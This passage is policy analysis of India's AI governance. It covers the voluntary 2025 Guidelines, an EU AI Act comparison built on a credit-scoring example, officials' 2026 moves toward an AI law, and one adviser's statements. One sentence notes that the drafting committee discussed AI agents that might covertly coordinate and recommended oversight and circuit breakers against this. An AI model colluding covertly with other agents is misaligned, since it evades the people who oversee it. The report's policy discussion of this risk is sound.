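The committee did find gaps in those statutes. India bans prenatal sex determination, for example, but an AI model that reads scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, so it asked for a review of that law. The committee also wanted amendments to the IT Act to settle who is liable when an AI system produces unlawful content, because it doubted that the Act's exemption for platforms covers many systems that generate or modify material.

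Companies would do much of the rest voluntarily, through codes, technical standards and audits. The committee cited Nasscom's playbook as an example. It suggested rewarding participants with official certification, technical help and access to sandboxes, and said regulators might later make some of the measures compulsory. It also favoured "techno-legal" methods, which build a legal requirement into the software. For instance, a data-sharing system might release a person's records only after receiving a digital token of consent.

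The Guidelines give sandboxes a smaller role than Ghosh had wanted. The committee proposed piloting them in high-risk fields in the "medium term", without giving dates. Companies would get "reasonable legal immunities", but would have to publish what they tested, what protections they used and what risks they saw. The last condition is valuable because it would produce some of the evidence that Allen found missing.

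The committee also recommended a national database of AI incidents reported by companies, regulators and individuals. Reports would be confidential and would not lead to penalties, so companies would have less reason to hide failures. Aviation has used confidential reporting successfully for decades, but airlines must also report serious accidents. A purely voluntary database would probably miss the failures that companies most want to hide.

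An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it, and its members would include ministries, regulators and NITI Aayog. A committee of experts would advise the group, and the recently created AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. Sector regulators would keep the power to enforce the law.

Several recommendations resemble things Ghosh had said earlier, though usually in a milder form:

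| Ghosh's earlier position | The Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Make sandboxes mainstream regulation (2024) | Pilot them in high-risk fields |
| Regulate for "the next five months" at best (2024) | Review rules periodically, at no set interval |
| Consult, try a rule and drop what fails (2019) | Gather evidence from voluntary measures and incident reports, then make some measures binding |
| Companies should show they are trustworthy before the law makes them (2023) | Voluntary codes, with rewards for taking part |
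| Do not view regulation through a "lens of existential risk" (2024) | Put present harms first, but also guard against loss of control over AI systems |

These ideas were common in Indian industry and government, so the overlap does not establish her influence. The last row is the clearest departure. The committee discussed AI agents that might covertly coordinate, and recommended human oversight, audit trails and automatic circuit breakers.

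### A credit-scoring start-up in the EU and in India

The European Union's AI Act also sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones and leaves most software alone, with separate rules for general-purpose models. EU legislators wrote the high-risk uses and the duties into a statute, and public authorities can fine companies that breach these duties. The Indian committee, by contrast, postponed defining the risk categories and left most new duties to sector regulators or to companies themselves.

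Suppose a start-up sells banks a model that scores loan applicants, and the model gives women lower scores than men with the same repayment record. Credit assessment is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the start-up has duties to meet before it sells the model. It must set up a risk-management process, document how the system works, build in record-keeping and human oversight, and examine its training data for bias, which should reveal the problem.

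The start-up then certifies its own compliance and registers the system in an EU database. No authority has to approve the system first, so on this point even the European law is less strict than MeitY's first advisory. The bank must assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights and tell applicants that it uses the system. An applicant it refuses can ask for an explanation of the system's part in the decision. For a small company, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower.

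None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, and the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying "in part". The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Until the rest takes effect, European borrowers have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

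In India the start-up has no comparable AI-specific duties. MeitY's committee asked companies like it to obey existing law, adopt voluntary safeguards, publish transparency reports and set up a channel for complaints. Binding rules affect it indirectly, through its bank customers, which the RBI regulates. The RBI's digital lending rules, first issued in 2022, require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions, and MeitY's committee expected them to cover fairness audits and the disclosure of AI credit scoring too. The RBI's own committee recommended that banks' boards approve an AI policy, supervise vendors and report failures, including bias.

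A careful bank would write tests for discrimination into the start-up's contract, but a careless one might not require any. The start-up can sell sooner and more cheaply than it could under the full European rules, but it may have to meet different demands from each bank.

The woman who was refused a loan is worse off in India, because the committee's table of existing laws that apply to AI harms covers discrimination in hiring but has no entry for lending. IndiaCorpLaw's *Financial Regulation in the Age of AI* (2026) found "limited clarity" about remedies for people harmed by the misuse of AI in banking and finance.

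The EU's delay gives Ghosh's argument some support, since legislators had to revise the Act before its main duties began. But in this example they moved the date by 16 months and kept the basic duties, so a company still knows roughly what to prepare for. The EU also goes further than the Guidelines on AI sandboxes, Ghosh's favourite instrument. According to the law firm VdA, member states must set them up by 2 August 2027, a deadline that the amendment also postponed.

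Ghosh has made no known statement on the EU AI Act. In her DIGITIMES Asia interview, she criticised how governments approached regulation but did not mention the Act.

### The case for enforcement

Critics of the voluntary approach had made their case before the Guidelines appeared. Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary, argued in *Regulation.ai@India* (2024) that India must not delay comprehensive regulation. In an April 2025 speech, the then vice-president, Jagdeep Dhankhar, called for an independent national AI authority and a right to contest automated decisions (Vice President of India, *Digital dystopia where humans serve algorithms or a humane society*, 2025). An article on the blog of the business school ISB proposed a law with compulsory impact assessments, a right to explanation and sanctions.

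Their common objection is that a company can ignore a voluntary code when compliance costs money, and that careful companies then lose business to careless ones. The government accepts part of this. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), published by its press office, PIB, acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", that liability is unclear and that users often have no effective way to complain.

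The drafters replied that the codes supplement the law, and that regulators should enforce existing law promptly when an AI system breaks it. For conduct that no law yet covers, they relied on published test results, outside audits and parliamentary hearings, and on competitors and civil society groups to report violations. Binding rules could follow if these measures failed. According to ANI, the junior minister Jitin Prasada also said the Guidelines do not permit unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI. That is true only where another law already restricts such deployment, because the Guidelines are not binding.

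The reply is fairly convincing for large consumer companies, whose failures journalists and rivals notice quickly. It is much less convincing for the credit-scoring start-up, which few people outside the banks have heard of. Competitors cannot inspect its model, and the applicants it harms cannot compare their scores with anyone else's. A narrow RBI rule could require lenders to compare applicants' scores, without a general AI law.

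The committee left room for such rules. It also suggested that MeitY publish a schedule for companies to comply with the voluntary measures within 9 to 12 months. By the time that period ended in November 2026, the government was planning a binding law.

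## India's move towards an AI law and Ghosh's statements, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025 the committee that drafted the Guidelines, with Ghosh as a member, concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. Seven months later the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India needed one. Ghosh spoke publicly about AI several times during this period, mainly about adoption, skills and India's dependence on foreign models. She is not known to have commented on the proposed law.

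### From promise to impact

In December 2025, as India prepared to host an international AI summit, Ghosh told the news agency ANI that the event would move the discussion "from promise to real impact creation". She said in the interview, published in The Tribune as *India prepared to lead for large-scale adoption of AI*, that India had long experience of technology destroying some jobs and creating others. She did not mention regulation, but said the difference now was the pace, so the country had to think harder about which skills it taught.

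At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Ghosh co-chaired the working group on economic growth and social good with the Netherlands and Indonesia. In *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (Singh and Ghosh, 2026), a July podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, she said the members found that "impact" meant something different to almost everyone in the room. Without a shared definition, she said, someone could run a pilot and call that impact.

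The group's main product was the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary collection of more than 80 success stories from over 30 countries that other countries can copy. Ghosh said many submissions described an innovation without showing what it had done for people, so the organisers had to be selective. The Commons should help a health ministry find a working tool, but it is less useful to a regulator, who also needs to know which tools failed.

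Ghosh gave a lecture to senior civil servants on 8 April. According to notes from the event, *LBSNAA · 17th Mid-Career Training Programme · Phase V · IAS Officers* (2026), AI could add $17 trillion to $26 trillion to the world economy by 2035, with 80% of it going to the United States and China. Ghosh wanted India to fight for 10%, or roughly $2 trillion.

That spring, Ghosh came closest to discussing governance in a newspaper column she wrote with V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser. According to The Goan's *India's AI pivot* (2026), they argued that the global race was shifting from building the most advanced models to spreading their use. They called for compatible data systems and coordinated institutions, and warned against fragmented governance. They may have meant agencies that build incompatible systems, but the warning would apply equally to regulators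 who each write their own AI rules, which is a risk of the sector-by-sector approach in the Guidelines.

### Rules on deepfakes

The government had already tightened the law on AI-generated content in February 2026, when it amended the IT Act's rules for online platforms. A platform such as X or Instagram must now take down AI-generated content within three hours of a court or other competent authority flagging it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The amendments cover material that AI has created or altered and that appears authentic, such as a fabricated video of a minister taking a bribe. They exclude routine editing, such as correcting the colours in a wedding video, as well as accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. The government later proposed that labels on synthetic video stay visible for its whole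 length.

These rules are binding, but they fit the approach in the Guidelines because they impose a narrow duty to address a known harm under an existing law. But the three hours start only when an authority acts, so a victim has to persuade one first. Nadkarni reported that on 1 July the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after Raghav Chadha, a member of Parliament, complained about deepfakes of himself. A commentary in SCC Online's *human-centric AI legislative framework in India* criticised the government for leaving users with no way to recover damages and for giving companies more compliance work without clear limits on what they may build.

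### Mythos and the case for a law

Pressure for a broader law came first from Parliament. On 30 March 2026 the standing committee on communications and information technology presented its report on AI (Lok Sabha Secretariat, 2026), in which it called for a comprehensive law, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). The government's new AI governance group also had to find gaps in existing law and decide whether to amend it.

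In April the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a general-purpose AI model. Indian ministers feared its effect on bank security and held an emergency meeting with the banks. The government called for "a very high degree of vigilance", according to The Week's *From Nirmala Sitharaman to Ashwini Vaishnaw, why India is running scared* (2026). The magazine saw few safeguards beyond a panel led by public-sector banks. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that by late May the software companies Infosys and TCS were testing their products against Mythos in a secure environment, and Infosys was looking to patch its widely used banking software.

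In early June, the RBI required banks and other firms it regulates to submit board-approved "gap assessments" of the cyber risks from frontier AI by 30 June, as Nadkarni recounted. A gap assessment compares a bank's existing defences with those it would need, in this case against attackers using a model as capable as Mythos.

On 24 June the RBI also published draft guidance on managing the risks of the models that lenders use, including AI systems they buy from other companies. If adopted, the guidance will affect the credit-scoring start-up in the earlier example through the banks that are its customers. It will help the woman who was refused a loan only if it requires banks to test for discrimination.

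Vaishnaw called for an AI-specific law in an interview with the Press Trust of India on 11 June, saying the world had changed since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. On 3 July the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that existing law had been adequate for early problems such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He gave no timetable. Rakesh Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reported that the main worries were cyber threats and deepfakes.

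Krishnan added a diplomatic reason two weeks later. He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now controlling access to some frontier models. He wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules" that did not stifle innovation, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

None of these officials said companies had ignored the voluntary codes. The drafting committee had wanted to try voluntary measures before making any binding, but the minister called for a law before the committee's suggested compliance period had ended.

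### "Imported intelligence"

Carnegie India released Ghosh's podcast interview on 2 July, three weeks after Vaishnaw's call for a law and a day before Krishnan's statement. Neither Ghosh nor her interviewer, Nidhi Singh, brought up legislation.

Her main argument was about who controls the technology. Singh suggested that India's advantage lay in deploying AI at scale as well as in frontier research. Ghosh rejected the idea that India could choose between the two. If foreign companies turn Indian data into models, she argued, India has to buy back "imported intelligence". Once hospitals, schools and government offices depend on it, a foreign government or company could cause a crisis by cutting it off. She was therefore "dead against diffusion without having the machinery to control" what India was spreading. (Asked which AI application she used most, she named Claude, which is Anthropic's.)

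This qualifies her 2024 position that India should stop debating and deploy. She now made deployment conditional on domestic capability, though not on a legal safeguard. American limits on access to frontier models make her concern about supply reasonable. But building models in India does not solve the problems that regulation is meant to solve, since those models can discriminate against borrowers as easily as American ones.

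Ghosh came closer to discussing regulation when she said that the best AI is invisible and that users should be able to forget about it, with the condition that "it has to be safe". She said her working group had asked how anyone could trust a system that runs unseen, but she did not say who should check that it is safe. Checking is harder when people cannot see the system. A payment app can hide its workings because the user sees whether the money arrived, but a borrower who is refused a loan has no such check, since she may not know that a model was involved.

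Ghosh described one safeguard, the "human sandwich", a phrase she attributed to the writer Dan Shipper. A person sets the task and its limits, AI does most of the work, and a person checks the result before anyone uses it. This works well for research, the example she gave, but less well for catching bias in lending, because a loan officer who reviews one application at a time will not notice a pattern across thousands.

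Later in July Ghosh gave a lecture on technology trends at CSIR-NIScPR, a government institute for science communication and policy research. Its subjects were emerging technology, AI and digital innovation, according to Odisha Diary's *CSIR-NIScPR Released Technical Report on Human-Centered AI and Hosted Distinguished Lecture* (2026). No remarks by her on regulation at that event have been found. On 17 November she told an audience in New Delhi that leadership in an age of AI should focus on "the benefit of citizens and the benefit of people", according to IANS's *AI era demands leadership as mission focused on human benefit* (2026). IANS reported no comments from her on rules or the planned law.

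Ghosh may have addressed the risks of advanced models. NITI Aayog lists a column titled "Mythos wake-up call: Questions India must answer" among its publications, but the list does not name the author.

### The delayed consultation paper

On 11 September the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said that riskier uses of AI needed more scrutiny "before deployment and throughout their life cycle". The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026) reported that she also asked whether the warning of an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over fears that self-improving AI could kill humans deserved close attention. In 2024 Ghosh had complained about governments that viewed AI in terms of such dangers.

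On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, as a basis for future regulation. The New Indian Express reported that safety was "the most important point" and that the paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills. He still wanted much of what the Guidelines had recommended. He said law alone could not regulate AI, so India needed a "techno-legal" solution, and the industry had to "take the primary responsibility". A statute along those lines could be fairly light-touch. Sitharaman's scrutiny before deployment might be stricter, depending on whether companies assess themselves or have to satisfy an official.

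On 23 October Vaishnaw was still promising consultations "in the coming weeks", as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) put it. By 6 December the consultation paper was four weeks overdue. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that MeitY attributed the delay to those developments, and noted global concerns about AI and encryption.

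Nasscom's view of the planned law is also unknown. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) covers a February summit panel on "smart regulation" at which Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, spoke, but the panel took place almost four months before Vaishnaw proposed a law. Vaishnaw said in June that he was already talking to the industry, so Nasscom may well have given him its opinion in private.

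### Has light-touch regulation been overtaken?

Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, urged India to abandon its light-touch stance and pass a comprehensive law that protects workers and prepares the country for geopolitical shocks. They cited American restrictions on advanced models. Ghosh worried about the same kind of risk, but she wanted Indian models in response, while they wanted legislation. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described a renewed debate over binding oversight and independent testing after incidents involving AI agents. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, focused more on what an AI law should contain than on getting one passed. He wanted to borrow the EU's risk-based design and, unlike the DPDP Act, hold the state to the same standard as business.

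A defender of Ghosh could answer that waiting allowed the government to write better-targeted rules. She is not known to have made this argument herself; it is inferred from her earlier statements. The deepfake rules of February 2026 give it some support because they define their target and list exceptions, whereas in March 2024 MeitY demanded permission for "unreliable" models without defining the word. But officials could have written a similar definition in 2024, since the improvement came from careful drafting and not from anything revealed by two more years of AI progress.

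The defence is stronger on cyber risk. An Indian law from 2024 would probably have focused on deepfakes and automated decisions, and it could not have stopped an American company from building Mythos. When the risk became clear, the RBI used its existing powers to give banks less than a month to assess it. That is good evidence for relying on sector regulators, at least where a strong one exists. Hospitals probably have no regulator with comparable authority over their software, and a general law could fill such gaps.

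Others still prefer to regulate AI sector by sector. Avirup Bose, a professor of competition law, argued in an article for JGU (2026) that companies already face overlapping rules. Because so much about AI is still unknown, he would rather let experts in each sector write their own rules. Regulators are continuing to do so. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that the telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in its industry on 30 October.

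The events count against Ghosh's advice that governments should stop viewing AI in terms of its worst dangers. Mythos, a frontier model built abroad, posed a serious though not existential danger to India, and it reached Indian banks before India had a comparable model. A government that had thought only about AI's opportunities would have been less ready for it.

MeitY's reason for the delay in December closely resembles Ghosh's 2024 claim that nobody knows what to regulate because AI keeps changing. But developers will keep releasing more capable models, so MeitY could give the same excuse for waiting next year. A consultation paper binds nobody, and MeitY can revise it when it learns more. In 2019, Ghosh herself proposed consulting, trying something and dropping what did not work. By that method, MeitY should publish the paper now and correct it later.
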